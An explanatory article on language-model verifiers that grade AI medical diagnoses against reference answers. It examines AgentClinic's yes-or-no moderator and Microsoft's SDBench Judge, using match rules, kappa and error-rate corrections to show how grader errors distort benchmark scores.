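# AI agents that check AI diagnoses against reference answers: what they add to safety in medicine and how they fail

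## What a verifier agent does and what its verdict depends on

Many tests of medical AI use two models. One makes a diagnosis, and the other compares it with a reference answer the testers already have. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated clinic that works this way. One model plays the doctor, questioning a simulated patient and ordering tests. In one case, it concludes from high blood sugar and weight loss that the patient has "Type 2 Diabetes with possible insulin resistance". The other model is given the correct diagnosis, "Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus", and must answer whether the two are the same disease. If it answers yes, the case counts as correct in the first model's score.

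The doctor agent makes the diagnosis, and the verifier compares it with a reference answer. Both are language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to interpret and produce text. A language model becomes an agent when a developer gives it a role, a goal and some means of acting, such as ordering a blood test, and lets it choose its next step. Many verifiers barely fit this definition, because they take in two pieces of text once and return a verdict. Papers also call the verifier a moderator, judge, evaluator or adjudicator. The reference answer is the diagnosis that counts as correct, and it may come from an exam key, a published case, a hospital record or a clinician. The match rule is the instruction that sets how much two diagnoses can differ in wording or detail and still count as the same.

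### Why a model does the comparing

A line of code can grade multiple-choice answers by checking whether the letters match. When the doctor agent answers in its own words, however, an exact text match can reject a correct diagnosis. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing but have no word in common. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of emergency diagnoses, gives the example of "CAD" and "coronary artery disease".

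Counting shared words instead of requiring identical text is still unreliable, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*. It can reject a correct diagnosis because the wording differs, as with "NSTEMI" and "acute non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction", which name the same kind of heart attack. It can also accept a wrong diagnosis because the wording is similar. A type A intramural haematoma and a descending aortic dissection are both emergencies in the wall of the aorta, but the first calls for surgery, while doctors usually manage the second with drugs. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) borrowed training methods from mathematics, where exact matching is routine, but concluded in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* that medical terms have too many aliases for exact matching to work.

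One way around the problem is to fix the vocabulary. *ClinVerse* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires the doctor agent to submit a code from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and scores it with fixed rules. The same code therefore always earns the same score, and no second model's biases can affect the result. But this partly shifts the difficulty to choosing the code, since a doctor agent can recognise the disease and still pick a neighbouring code.

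The other alternative is to have a physician check the diagnosis. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Mayo Clinic, still treats expert review as the gold standard, but experts are scarce and disagree with one another. Verifiers exist mainly because physicians take much longer to do the same work. In one project the review describes, clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from hospital summaries. In another, a model graded a summary in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes.

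### Where developers use verifiers

Verifier agents are most often used to score benchmarks, fixed sets of cases on which researchers compare models, so a wrong verdict shifts a published score. Wu and colleagues tested ten models on 400 real emergency visits for chest pain and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade each diagnosis against the one in the hospital's discharge record.

A verifier's verdict can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that earn a higher reward. *CURE-Med* (2026), a project on medical reasoning in several languages, used GPT-4.1 to score from 0 to 1 how closely each answer matched the reference in clinical meaning, and fed that score back into training. Passing a wrong answer in training can do more harm than miscounting one case in a benchmark, because it rewards whatever produced the wrong answer, and the model may then produce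 more like it.

Verifiers can also audit an AI system's decisions once the patient's outcome is clear. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 300 cases, 192 of them real hospital admissions, and gave the AI systems the evidence in the order clinicians could have had it. A model that had the final diagnosis from each record then graded every decision along the way. This was a research study, but a hospital could run the same procedure on a live service, some weeks after the decisions were made.

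All of these depend on somebody already having the answer. While a patient is in the emergency department with chest pain, there is usually no discharge diagnosis yet, so a verifier in the sense above has no reference answer to use. A model that checks clinical advice at that point (a supervising agent) has to judge it from the symptoms and test results, which is much closer to making the diagnosis again. Genovese and colleagues warn that a model capable of a flawed recommendation may also endorse one. A model's good record at comparing answers with a reference is therefore weak evidence that it can supervise without one.

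### What has to hold for a verdict to be right

A verifier can pass a wrong answer (a false pass) or fail a correct one (a false fail). Its verdict reliably describes the patient only if the reference is true of the patient, the match rule is clinically sound, and the verifier applies the rule correctly. If each condition held in 95 cases out of 100, independently of the others, all three would hold in about 86.

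Exam answer keys and hospital records both contain errors, and a verifier that applies a wrong reference answer will mark a doctor agent's correct diagnosis as wrong.

Match rules vary more than a reader of benchmark scores might expect. Most accept synonyms. Beyond that they part ways:

- *MedRoundsQA* (2026) accepts "pneumonia" for "community-acquired pneumonia", but rejects an answer that is only a symptom or that mentions the right disease only to rule it out.
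- *ROUNDS* (2026) tells its verifier that a complication of a disease is not the same disease.
- The rule in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) ignores severity, site and complications, so that "severe postpartum endometritis with parametrial abscess and sepsis" equals "endometritis".
- *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) passes a pair if one diagnosis merely specifies the other, or is a laboratory indicator of it.

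How much the grading rule matters depends on the disease. A type A aortic dissection is a tear that involves the first stretch of the aorta and usually needs an urgent operation. A type B tear is further along, and doctors more often treat it with drugs. If a patient has type A and the doctor agent answers "type B", a rule that ignores site would, read literally, pass that answer. Wu and colleagues' rule would fail it, because they count only 4 and 5 on a five-point scale as correct, and confusing one sub-type with another earns a 3. The lowest score goes to a wrong diagnosis that would change the patient's management, or to an answer that leaves out a time-critical disease.

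Asking whether treatment would change seems the better test for any claim about safety, though not for every purpose. The rule that ignores site and severity was used only to sort answers between a correct diagnosis and two decoys, and a loose rule does little harm there if the decoys are different diseases.

A verifier can misapply a sound rule. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports a grading model that marked a claim as unsupported because it treated a difference in wording between closely related infections of the nose and sinuses as a real mismatch. Medical experts marked the same claim as supported. Wu and colleagues also found that their verifier was too strict. It scored answers 0.32 points too low on average before they calibrated their scale against a clinician's ratings, and 0.03 points too low afterwards. This is an improvement, but an average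 near zero can also come from large errors that cancel. *EarlyDx* reports a more direct check, a manual review of 100 sampled cases in which the reviewer counted the same number of matching diagnoses as the verifier in 94.

### What a pass leaves out

Wu and colleagues withhold the doctor agent's reasoning so that the verifier grades only the diagnosis. This allows a fair comparison between models and physicians, but a correct diagnosis reached by luck or after a dangerous delay gets the same pass as one reached by good medicine.

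In the hospital audit by Chen and colleagues, the AI system made at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm before reaching an acceptable diagnosis in 55.2% of the replayed cardiology cases that ended in one. The figure was 76.2% on admissions from a US hospital database and 39.6% on shorter written cases. The most frequent fault was omitting something urgent. These rates are based on physicians' ratings of a sample, which matters because the grading model alone rated about twice as many decisions unsafe as the physicians did. The estimates are also imprecise (the 95% interval for the cardiology figure is 42.9% to 66.9%), and the harm is only potential because nobody acted on the decisions. But even the low end is far too high to treat a correct diagnosis as a sign of safe care.

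It is harder to establish whether the stated reasons actually drive the diagnosis. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested this by asking six models 150 exam questions and having them list the clinical facts behind each answer, then deleting those facts from the question one at a time and asking again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer, and the share was lower for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models take shortcuts and then justify their answers in clinical language. Redundant clues could also explain part of the result. An easy case often contains several clues that each point to the same disease, so removing any one of them should leave a good diagnostician's answer unchanged.

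*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Across 3,033 combinations of case and model, the scores for diagnosis and written reasoning never differed by three points or more. This supports the view that right answers with plainly bad explanations were rare in that test. It does not rule out superficial pattern matching, although the paper concludes that it does, because the reasoning score measured how well the written explanation matched an expert panel's, and a model can write a good explanation for an answer it reached in some other way.

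*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) argues that a verifier that scores only the final action during training can reward a procedure that happened to work on the training cases but would fail when the case changes.

### Measuring the verifier

Researchers test a verifier by having physicians grade some of the same answers and comparing the verdicts. Treating the physicians' verdicts as correct, they calculate the verifier's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers that it fails. False fails lower sensitivity, and false passes lower specificity.

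Papers often report raw agreement instead, the share of answers on which verifier and physician give the same verdict. This can flatter a verifier. If nearly all the answers are correct, a verifier that passes everything will agree with the physician nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

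Here $P_o$ is the raw agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the two raters passed answers at their usual rates but independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Consider two sets of 100 answers. In each, verifier and physician agree on 90 and disagree on 10, five each way.

| | Mostly correct answers | Half correct answers |
|---|---|---|
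| Both pass | 80 | 45 |
| Both fail | 10 | 45 |
| False passes | 5 | 5 |
| False fails | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 90% |
| Specificity | 67% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.80 |

In the set of mostly correct answers, each rater passes 85 of 100. By chance, both would pass 72.25% of the answers (0.85 × 0.85) and both would fail 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15), so $P_e$ is 0.745 and kappa is 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61. In the half-correct set, each rater passes 50 of 100, so $P_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. The lower kappa in the mostly correct set reflects a safety problem, because the verifier passed five of the 15 wrong answers.

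Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give a more extreme case. Two raters both pass 90 of 100 answers, and each fails five that the other passes. Raw agreement is again 90%, but kappa is −0.05. Shankar and Bangdiwala treat such results as a paradox and recommend a different statistic, which is about 0.9 for the same table. If one rater is a verifier and the other is the reference, kappa seems more useful here, because the verifier caught none of the five wrong answers.

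Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the proportion of answers that are correct. A verifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 when half the answers are correct and about 0.59 when nine in ten are, even though its error rates are the same. Kappas from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, and a paper that reports sensitivity and specificity separately is more informative.

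The mix also affects the verifier's score. The share of answers it passes is the doctor agent's apparent accuracy, and in both columns of the table this equals the true accuracy because the false passes and false fails cancel. They may not cancel for another model. If the verifier from the mostly correct column kept its error rates and graded a doctor agent that was right only half the time, it would pass about 64% of the answers, overstating the agent's accuracy by about 14 points.

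Agreement in practice can fall well below the values in either column. In the hospital audit, the grading model and the physicians had a kappa of 0.54 on whether a final diagnosis was acceptable, and only 0.21 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe. The model's errors don't explain all of this disagreement, because clinicians also disagree with each other. When ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors for potential harm, their agreement was only 0.16 on a version of kappa for several raters. A low kappa against one physician can therefore mean that the verifier is poor or that physicians differ on the question, and several physicians must grade the same answers to tell which.

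## AgentClinic: a yes-or-no check against the known diagnosis

AgentClinic is the simulated clinic behind the diabetes example. Other researchers have reused its verifier several times, although its developers published no comparison of the verifier's verdicts with physicians' grades. Schmidgall and colleagues built the benchmark because an exam question includes the history, examination findings and test results in one paragraph, while a doctor has to find out most of this by asking. They released it as a preprint in May 2024, and *npj Digital Medicine* published it in April 2026.

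### What each agent knows

Four language models share each case, and each starts with different information.

| Agent | What it has | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A brief objective, such as evaluating a patient with chest pain and palpitations | Asks questions, orders tests, gives a diagnosis |
| Patient | Symptoms and medical history, but no diagnosis | Answers the doctor agent's questions |
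| Measurement | Examination findings and test results | Returns a result when the doctor agent requests it |
| Moderator | The correct diagnosis and the doctor agent's final statement | Answers yes or no |

The doctor agent has 20 turns in most of the experiments. A turn is one message from the doctor agent and one reply, so ordering a test uses one turn, the same as asking a question. After the last turn, the agent has to give a diagnosis.

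The main set contains 215 cases from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. A second set draws on MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records. A third uses 120 case challenges with images from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. Two further sets contain 260 specialist cases and 749 cases across seven languages. GPT-4 converted each exam and hospital case into a structured file with separate parts for each agent, and the team checked the files by hand.

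### From consultation to verdict

In the diabetes case, the doctor agent's closing sentence gives both its diagnosis, type 2 diabetes "with possible insulin resistance", and its evidence, including ketones in the urine and weight loss. The moderator receives the whole sentence with the reference answer, and its prompt allows only a "Yes" or "No" on whether the diagnosis and the reference answer are the same disease.

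Yes is the right verdict because insulin resistance is an ordinary part of type 2 diabetes. A physician might still notice the ketones and weight loss, which are more typical of type 1, and want to rule out type 1. The moderator has to decide only whether two descriptions match, not whether type 1 has been ruled out.

The prompt also leaves the model to decide most of what counts as a match. "The same disease" covers synonyms and abbreviations, such as the paper's example of "PE" for pulmonary embolism, but the prompt gives no guidance on sub-types, complications or answers that name two candidates. A graded scale like the one in Microsoft's diagnosis benchmark can handle some of these cases. A one-word reply is also hard to audit. If a reviewer disagrees with a "No", the output doesn't show whether the moderator misread the text, applied a strict standard or missed a synonym.

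Another weakness is that the moderator can read the doctor agent's argument as well as its conclusion, so a confident list of findings might push a borderline verdict toward yes. Wu and colleagues avoided this in their chest-pain study by withholding the reasoning.

The moderator receives only that closing statement, not the rest of the consultation. When Schmidgall and colleagues reviewed a sample of GPT-4's dialogues by hand, they found that it had uncovered an average of 67% of the relevant information that the exam question would have supplied, and 72% in the cases it diagnosed correctly.

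AgentClinic records a "No" both when the doctor agent names the wrong disease and when it gives no diagnosis. When the team cut the limit from 20 turns to 10, GPT-4's score fell from 52% to 25%, partly because the doctor agent sometimes gave no diagnosis. A missing diagnosis leaves the clinician to work out the case, while a wrong one may lead to the wrong treatment.

### The 2024 scores

The journal version still covers models from 2024 and earlier, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. On the main set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.1%, GPT-4 51.6% and Llama 2 70B 4.5%. Three physicians working under the same limits averaged 54%, but with a margin of 28.5 points either way, which is too wide to rank them against any of the better models. The models' margins are much smaller (3.3 points for Claude, 1.3 for Llama 2), but they are about one standard error for 215 cases, so a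 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide.

These scores also depend on the models in the other roles. GPT-4 as the doctor agent scored 52% with a GPT-4 patient and 46% when Mixtral, a weaker open model, played the patient. The grader can also differ between studies. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) reports 29.2% on the *New England Journal* cases, against 37.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original work when it received the images at the start. The newer study used GPT-4o-mini as the patient, measurement agent and moderator "due to their simpler roles", so the two figures come from different graders as well as different doctor agents.

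Comparing two diagnoses is probably easier than making one. But telling similar diagnoses apart still takes medical knowledge, and GPT-4o-mini scored only 8.0% as a doctor agent on the same cases.

### The missing test of the moderator

Three clinicians rated 20 AgentClinic dialogues from 1 to 10. The average scores were 6.2 for the realism of the doctor, 6.7 for the patient, 6.3 for the measurement agent and 5.8 for the doctor's empathy. The clinicians did not rate the moderator's verdicts. Schmidgall and colleagues write that they validated each component on its core task, but their only evidence for the moderator comes from other people's work. They acknowledge that they did not explore how much the results depend on the moderator's model or prompt.

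AgentClinic's main evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found that strong language models agree with people's preferences between chat replies more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. This is weak support for a diagnostic verifier. Preferences between chat replies are partly a matter of taste, so two raters can disagree without either being wrong, and 80% may be close to the best any rater could do. But there is a definite answer to whether a ruptured tendon is the same injury as a sprain, and a verifier that got a fifth of such questions wrong would be poorly suited to ranking models whose scores are a few points apart.

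An agreement rate also can't show whether a verifier's scores are too high or too low.

### From apparent accuracy to true accuracy

If a verifier's sensitivity and specificity are known, the effect of its errors on a score is easy to work out. Let $a$ be the doctor agent's true accuracy, $Se$ the verifier's sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. A share $a$ of the answers is correct, and the verifier passes a fraction $Se$ of them. The other $1 - a$ are wrong, and it passes a fraction $1 - Sp$ of those by mistake. The apparent accuracy $p$ is the sum:

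$$p = Se \times a + (1 - Sp) \times (1 - a)$$

Nobody has published these values for AgentClinic's moderator. Suppose, for illustration, that sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity 0.96.

| True accuracy | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0% | 3.6% | 12.6% |
| 52% | 46.8% | 1.9% | 48.7% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 0.4% | 81.4% |

This verifier overstates a doctor agent's accuracy when the true accuracy is below about 29% and understates it when the true accuracy is higher. It also shrinks the differences between agents, so a true gap of 80 percentage points between the weakest and strongest agents is measured as 68.8.

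The verifier understates the accuracy of the best doctor agents, which matters more now than it did in 2024 because models have improved so much. With these error rates, even a perfect doctor agent would score only 90%. If an agent's true accuracy is 90%, the verifier fails 18.6% of its answers, and nearly half of those are correct. Anyone reviewing the failed answers for dangerous diagnoses would spend much of their time on correct ones.

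Solving the equation for $a$ gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$a = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

With the same assumed values, true accuracy would be about 55.3% for GPT-4 (measured at 51.6%), 67.6% for Claude (measured at 62.1%) and 0.6% for Llama 2 (measured at 4.5%). The order stays the same, but the gaps widen. The uncertainty also grows, because dividing by 0.86 raises a standard error of 3.3 points to 3.8, and this doesn't include uncertainty about the moderator's own error rates. If the assumed specificity were 0.95, Llama 2's corrected accuracy would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. This suggests that the moderator's specificity on Llama 2's answers was higher than 0.95, though sampling error could also produce such a result.

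### What a score of 4.5% rules out

Llama 2's low score puts an upper limit on the moderator's false-pass rate, even without physicians' grades. In the first equation, $p$ is a weighted average of the share of correct answers that pass ($Se$) and the share of wrong answers that pass ($1 - Sp$), so it lies between them. If the moderator passes correct answers at least as often as wrong ones, which seems a safe assumption, the false-pass rate can't be higher than $p$, which is 4.5% for Llama 2.

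The moderator passed about ten of Llama 2's 215 answers and rejected the rest. Even if all ten were wrong, wrongly passed answers would make up about 4.5% of the total. Allowing for sampling error, about 7% is a safer upper limit.

This is stronger evidence than the 80% agreement on chat preferences. If the moderator had passed a fifth of all wrong answers, a doctor agent that never made a correct diagnosis would have scored about 20%, and Llama 2 scored far less. But the low score is only evidence that the moderator rarely passed wrong answers. A moderator that answered "No" to nearly everything, including correct diagnoses, would also have produced a low score.

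It may also not hold for better doctor agents, because the false-pass rate depends on what kind of wrong answers the verifier judges. A weak model can fail in obvious ways, such as naming a disease of a different organ or running out of turns without a diagnosis. A stronger model's wrong answers are more often close to the correct diagnosis.

AgentClinic's own results contain some evidence of this. In the *New England Journal* cases, 60% of GPT-4's wrong answers were among the multiple-choice options that the journal had printed for readers, although these options were not shown to GPT-4. *Adaptive Reasoning and Acting in Medical Language Agents* (Dutta and Hsiao, 2024) lists individual answers from 15 of the exam cases. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave no answer, while GPT-4 diagnosed a fibroadenoma where the reference was a phyllodes tumour. These breast lumps look similar, but surgeons normally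 remove a phyllodes tumour with a margin of healthy tissue, while a fibroadenoma can often be left in place. The moderator rejected GPT-4's answer, so this example shows only that stronger models produce near misses, not how often the moderator accepts them.

The effect could be large. Suppose a verifier passes 2% of plainly wrong answers and 20% of near misses. If 10% of a doctor agent's errors are near misses, the overall false-pass rate is 3.8%, which would be below Llama 2's limit. If 60% are near misses, the same verifier's rate rises to 12.8%. A low false-pass rate on Llama 2's answers is therefore weak evidence about how often the same moderator would pass a current model's mistakes.

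### What a proper test would involve

More recent benchmarks have compared their verifiers with physicians. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), which tests models on the decisions of a general practitioner, had two senior physicians score diagnoses with the same rubric as its verifier, GPT-5.4. The average kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.92. Because GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested, the researchers rescored three leading models with Claude Opus 4.7, and the ranking stayed the same. For the choice between treating and referring a patient, they used fixed code instead of the verifier to compare the agent's final action with a label that clinicians had validated.

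This is much better evidence than AgentClinic has for its moderator. But kappa combines false passes and false fails in one number, so it can't give the two error rates that the correction needs.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark on summarising clinical evidence, describes a more careful procedure for a planned comparison. Two candidate verifiers will regrade the same answers under the same wording before anyone opens the physicians' grades. If several physicians take part, each will grade without seeing the others' grades, and the developers will report the agreement between physicians first. The main verifier will be the one with the higher macro-F1, which scores each type of verdict separately and then averages the scores, so a verifier can't do well just by getting the more common verdict right.

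A comparable test for AgentClinic would need many wrong answers from strong doctor agents. If physicians judged 50 answers wrong and the moderator had passed two of them, the estimated false-pass rate would be 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. With 20 false passes among 500 wrong answers, the rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 2.5% to 6%. Because a strong model produces few wrong answers per hundred cases, researchers would need to take a large random sample of its answers or deliberately select failures and near misses.

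### A score is not a safeguard

The name "moderator" may cause confusion because in some other multi-agent medical systems, a moderator reviews the discussion before the system gives its answer. AgentClinic's moderator comes in after the doctor agent has finished, and its verdict affects only the score. If the doctor agent misses a pulmonary embolism, the moderator answers "No" but doesn't order a scan or alert a clinician.

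AgentClinic's moderator has the reference answer, which its prompt depends on, but its only evidence from the interaction is whatever the doctor agent repeats in its closing statement. Dutta and Hsiao describe the moderator as determining whether the diagnosis is correct "based on the information gathered during the interaction", which would better describe a supervising agent.

The verdict is then used to improve the doctor agent. When a diagnosis fails, the doctor model writes itself a correction, the simulated patient starts over, and the loop repeats until an answer passes. In the first case, GPT-3.5 diagnosed Guillain-Barré syndrome in a patient with myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscles to tire quickly. Its correction was to respond to double vision, trouble climbing stairs and weak arms by ordering an acetylcholine receptor antibody test instead of an MRI scan. On the next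 attempt it reached the right diagnosis with 12 questions and one test, compared with 19 questions and one test for GPT-4.

Dutta and Hsiao present this as a doctor agent learning from its mistakes, and such a correction might help with similar patients later. But the result on the same patient is weak evidence of how the agent would perform in a clinic. The loop can detect that the first diagnosis was wrong only because someone supplied the right one in advance, and the correction comes close to naming the disease by prescribing the test that helps identify it. Repeated attempts also give the verifier more chances to pass a wrong answer. If it passed 4% of wrong answers and its errors were independent, a doctor agent that gave five wrong answers would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one passed.

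Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Next-Generation Medical Agent*, correctly describe AgentClinic as a simulation for evaluating models, but they also count it as one of three "medical AI agents", alongside two systems that produce diagnoses. They replace GPT-4 with OpenAI's o1 in AgentClinic's separate modules to look for improvements. This makes sense for a diagnostic system, where a better module can mean better advice, but one of AgentClinic's modules is the patient. A more forthcoming simulated patient can raise the score, as the comparison between GPT-4 and Mixtral patients suggests, but a hospital can't make the same change to its real patients.

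A safeguard has to catch an error while there is still time to act, and without knowing the right answer. The supervising agent in the US government's ADVOCATE programme has this task. AgentClinic comes closest to using a verdict in later care with an optional learning tool that Schmidgall and colleagues built for the doctor agent. After each case, the tool compares the diagnosis with the known answer. If they match, the doctor agent writes a short summary of the reasoning that worked, and the tool retrieves it for similar cases. In a hospital, the tool would have to wait for follow-up, so it could help only later patients. If the check wrongly passed a diagnosis, the tool would also store faulty reasoning as a success for the doctor agent to reuse.

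## Microsoft's diagnosis benchmark: how much difference in wording to accept

AgentClinic's moderator can answer only yes or no, so a nearly right diagnosis gets the same "No" as a completely wrong one. Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) uses a verifier, the Judge, to score each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, and the line between 3 and 4 depends on whether the difference from the reference answer would change the patient's treatment. The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described the benchmark, and *Science* published a later version of the paper on 22 October 2026.

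### How a case runs

SDBench turns 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between 2017 and 2025, into simulated consultations. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to tumour-induced low blood sugar in a newborn. The doctor agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case it learns only that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and respiratory failure, that scans show cloudy patches in the lungs, and that red cells make up 56.9% of the blood. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, but it can commit only once.

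A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and answers the requests. It refuses vague requests, doesn't interpret findings, and releases a test result only if the doctor agent orders that specific test. If the published case never mentions the test, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case. Nori and colleagues first had it reply "Not Available", but this revealed which lines of enquiry were off track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as potentially problematic and agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis.

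After the doctor agent gives its final diagnosis, the Judge receives that diagnosis, the reference answer from the journal and the whole case file.

Microsoft also built a doctor agent for the benchmark, MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays five physicians, each with a different job. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and another looks for evidence against the leading candidate. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a patient with months of falls, weak legs, easy bruising and bleeding gums. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disorders and gave a vague explanation combining several factors. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet almost without fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

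In the preprint, the most accurate version of MAI-DxO scored 85.5% on the 304 cases, and 21 physicians averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent ones. Nori and colleagues had barred the physicians from looking anything up, because the published cases are online. The *Science* version has a fairer comparison. MAI-DxO scored 83%, while physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The headline claim went from four times as accurate as physicians in the preprint to "more than twice as accurate" in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The system's lead was even smaller on a separate set of more typical emergency cases, where it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

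All of these percentages depend on the minimum score at which the benchmark counts a diagnosis as correct rather than a near miss. On the project page for the published version, *SDBench* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, that minimum is still 4. The page also links to the Judge's prompts, so other researchers can inspect them.

### The five-point scale

Physicians wrote the rubric that the Judge uses to compare the two diagnoses on core disease, cause, site in the body, level of detail, and completeness.

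| Score | What earns it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same disease as the reference, or a more specific version of it, with no unrelated or incorrect additions | Pass |
| 4 | The right core disease, with a secondary detail missing or slightly wrong; management would stay largely the same | Pass |
| 3 | The right general category, with a major error in cause, site or a critical detail, or with an unrelated diagnosis added | Fail |
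| 2 | Only a superficial likeness, such as an effect of the disease without its cause | Fail |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap; acting on the diagnosis would probably harm the patient | Fail |

A cut-off based on management suits a claim about safety, but whether a difference in wording would change management can depend on the stage of treatment. Nori and colleagues give the example of two physicians who write "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus", both meaning an infection of the heart's lining or valves, and arrive at "identical treatment decisions". This is plausible on the first day, when doctors often start broad antibiotics before the blood culture results are back. Once the laboratory has identified the bacterium, the choice of antibiotic and the length of treatment depend on it. A doctor agent in SDBench can order the cultures, so an answer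 that leaves out the bacterium may come from an agent that never looked for it. The rubric doesn't specify whether the Judge should consider the first day's treatment or the whole course.

Giving the top score to a more specific answer creates a different problem. If the reference is "pneumonia" and the doctor agent answers "pneumococcal pneumonia", a verifier that has only the two phrases can't determine whether the extra word is a correct finding or a guess. The Judge can check the case file for the culture result. This is probably the best reason to give it the file, even though published cases are written with some hindsight.

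### What 112 graded answers can show

Nori and colleagues tested the Judge on the 56 most recent cases, which they had kept hidden while developing the system. For each case, Microsoft's in-house physicians independently graded one diagnosis from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and one from the physicians who had taken the test. After reducing all scores to pass or fail, the team measured how well the Judge agreed with these graders and found a kappa of 0.70 for the AI diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. The Judge and the graders disagreed on five of the 112 answers, and in four of those the graders thought the Judge had been too strict.

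These numbers are enough to reconstruct most of the underlying counts. If each answer had a single physician verdict, only one way of dividing the five disagreements between the two sets gives both kappas.

| | AI diagnoses | Human diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 49 | 8 |
| Both fail | 4 | 46 |
| Disagree | 3 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 94.6% | 96.4% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.87 |

The lower kappa for AI diagnoses is weak evidence that the Judge handles them worse. Raw agreement is nearly the same in both sets, and kappa is lower mainly because so few of the AI diagnoses were wrong.

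This is also the main weakness of the test. One of the five disagreements was a false pass, and the kappas are consistent with it being either an AI or a human diagnosis. If it was an AI diagnosis, the Judge passed one of the five AI answers that the graders considered wrong, and the 95% confidence interval for its false-pass rate on AI answers is about 0.5% to 72%. If it was a human diagnosis, the Judge passed none of four wrong AI answers, and the interval is 0% to 60%. So the test shows almost nothing about how often the Judge passes a wrong diagnosis from MAI-DxO, the error that matters most for safety.

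The human set contains 46 or 47 wrong answers, and the Judge passed at most one of them. This reassuring result may not apply to MAI-DxO if the physicians' mistakes were easier to recognise, for the same reason that Llama 2's failures provided little evidence about near misses in AgentClinic.

The test supports the comparison between MAI-DxO and the physicians, because no plausible error in the Judge would close the gap between them. Across both sets, the Judge passed 57 of the 61 answers that the graders considered correct and failed 50 of the 51 that they considered wrong. Correcting the preprint's scores for these error rates raises MAI-DxO from 85.5% to about 91% and leaves the physicians at about 20%, so the Judge's strictness probably lowered MAI-DxO's score. Even if the Judge had passed half of MAI-DxO's wrong answers, which the AI set can't rule out, MAI-DxO's true accuracy would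 still be around 82%.

The Judge and the graders disagreed on 5.4% of the AI diagnoses, so a small gap between two systems' scores could come from how they phrase their answers. For example, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% on its own and 81.9% inside the standard version of MAI-DxO, a 3.3-point difference that Nori and colleagues didn't find statistically significant. The Judge also ran on o3, and a model may not be able to grade its own output fairly.

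The kappas come from the 2025 preprint, and the *Science* version includes tests with GPT-5. A better doctor agent makes fewer errors, so repeating the check on 56 of its answers would give even less information about false passes.

### One answer under three rules

Suppose a patient has a type A aortic dissection, the kind that usually needs urgent surgery, and the doctor agent answers "aortic dissection".

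The loosest of the three rules accepts a broader, related category as a match, so "aortic dissection" passes. Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025) used such a rule in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* to grade Claude models on 2,000 cases from a US emergency department, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the verifier.

Under SDBench's rubric, an answer that leaves out the type would probably fail. The type describes where the tear is and determines whether the patient needs surgery, so omitting it looks like an error in "critical specificity", which earns a 3. But a grader could also treat it as a missing secondary detail and award a 4. The Judge has to know how the type affects treatment to choose between these scores, so the verifier still needs medical knowledge even when the rule is based on management.

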